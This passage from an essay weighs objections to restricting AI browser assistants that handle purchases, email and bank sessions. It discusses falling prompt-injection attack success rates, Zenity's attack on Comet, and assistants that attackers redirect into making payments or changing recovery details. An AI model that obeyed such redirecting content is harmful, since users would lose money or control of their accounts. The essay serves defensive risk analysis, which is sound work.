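Changing recovery details gets the same grade, in this case because no card limit or bank alert covers the damage. Users should make the change themselves, with the assistant logged out.

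### Objections to restricting the assistant

**Attack success rates have fallen sharply.** In Anthropic's 2025 pilot, safeguards cut the rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, eWeek reported. By late 2026, Anthropic was reporting a rate below 0.08% for its extension. The tests differ, so the the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is clear enough that the rate fell. At some point, restrictions on small purchases will cost more than they save. In the invented example, if the chance of redirection were 0.01%, the £60 card would save less than 50 pence a year.

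This objection is reasonable for small sums but weak for large ones, because a lower rate does not reduce the maximum loss. Attackers also have more reason to keep trying when the reward is high. Anthropic does not treat its own figure as sufficient, and on the page that gives it, the company strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts.

**Restrictions make an assistant much less useful.** Without email, accounts or a payment method, it cannot do many of the things people want it to do. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses will not fit its rule, such as tasks that run in the background with nobody available to approve an action. Restrictions also affect some people more than others. Someone whose disability makes checkout pages hard to use may benefit greatly from an assistant that completes the purchase, and requiring them to do the last step could defeat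 the purpose.

An assistant that is restricted at the dangerous step can still be useful, because in many tasks most of the work comes earlier. Comparing twenty shops takes an hour, while paying one of them takes a minute. For users who also need help with paying, a low-limit card is better than a confirmation step because it lets the assistant finish the purchase. Email is different because reading the messages is both the useful part and the part that exposes the user to risk. Anyone who wants an assistant to manage their inbox has to accept some of that risk.

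**The duty to protect users falls largely on vendors, because most users keep the defaults.** Few people will set up a second browser profile, and Comet users who kept the default settings missed most of the protections added after Zenity's attack. Willison's warning that vendors will not save users from dangerous combinations of tools describes the situation in 2025, but it does not excuse the vendors. Anthropic says users remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser, but a statement like that does little to protect someone who never opened the settings.

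The objection is about who should set the limits, and it does not weaken the argument for having them. Vendors can block banking sites until the user allows one, start the assistant logged out, and require a spending limit before the first purchase. Anthropic's empty list for health organisations shows that such a default is practical. The user still has to make some decisions, because the vendor does not know which account holds the rent money or which email address can be used to reset the passwords for other accounts.

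People already accept the risk of fraud when they pay by card on unfamiliar sites and let shops save the number, although criminals often steal card details. Demanding near-certain safety only from AI assistants would be inconsistent.

Card payments are tolerable partly because issuers decline suspicious charges, the law caps many cardholders' losses, and chargebacks recover some of the rest. It is therefore reasonable to let an assistant use a card with a spending limit without waiting for a perfect model. The case for giving it access to a bank session is much weaker, because transfers are harder to recover and it is unsettled whether a payment counts as unauthorised when an attacker has redirected the assistant.

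### When waiting would be reasonable

It is reasonable to use an assistant without restrictions while the vendor improves its model if the possible loss is small and recoverable, such as when a logged-out assistant searches for flights, or if someone else has agreed to cover the loss. A bank's or vendor's written promise to refund payments made by an assistant that an attacker has redirected would be a better reason to go without restrictions than another fall in attack success rates, because the company would lose money if it had underestimated the risk.

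Users can also wait and keep doing a task by hand, which makes sense when the task needs broad access, happens rarely and could cause a loss they cannot afford. Someone who mainly wants help moving savings loses very little by waiting, and their own bank may offer a safer option before anyone makes a model that cannot be redirected. An employer whose staff spend hours each day copying data between systems loses more by waiting, so it has more reason to restrict the assistant to approved sites and give it narrow credentials now.
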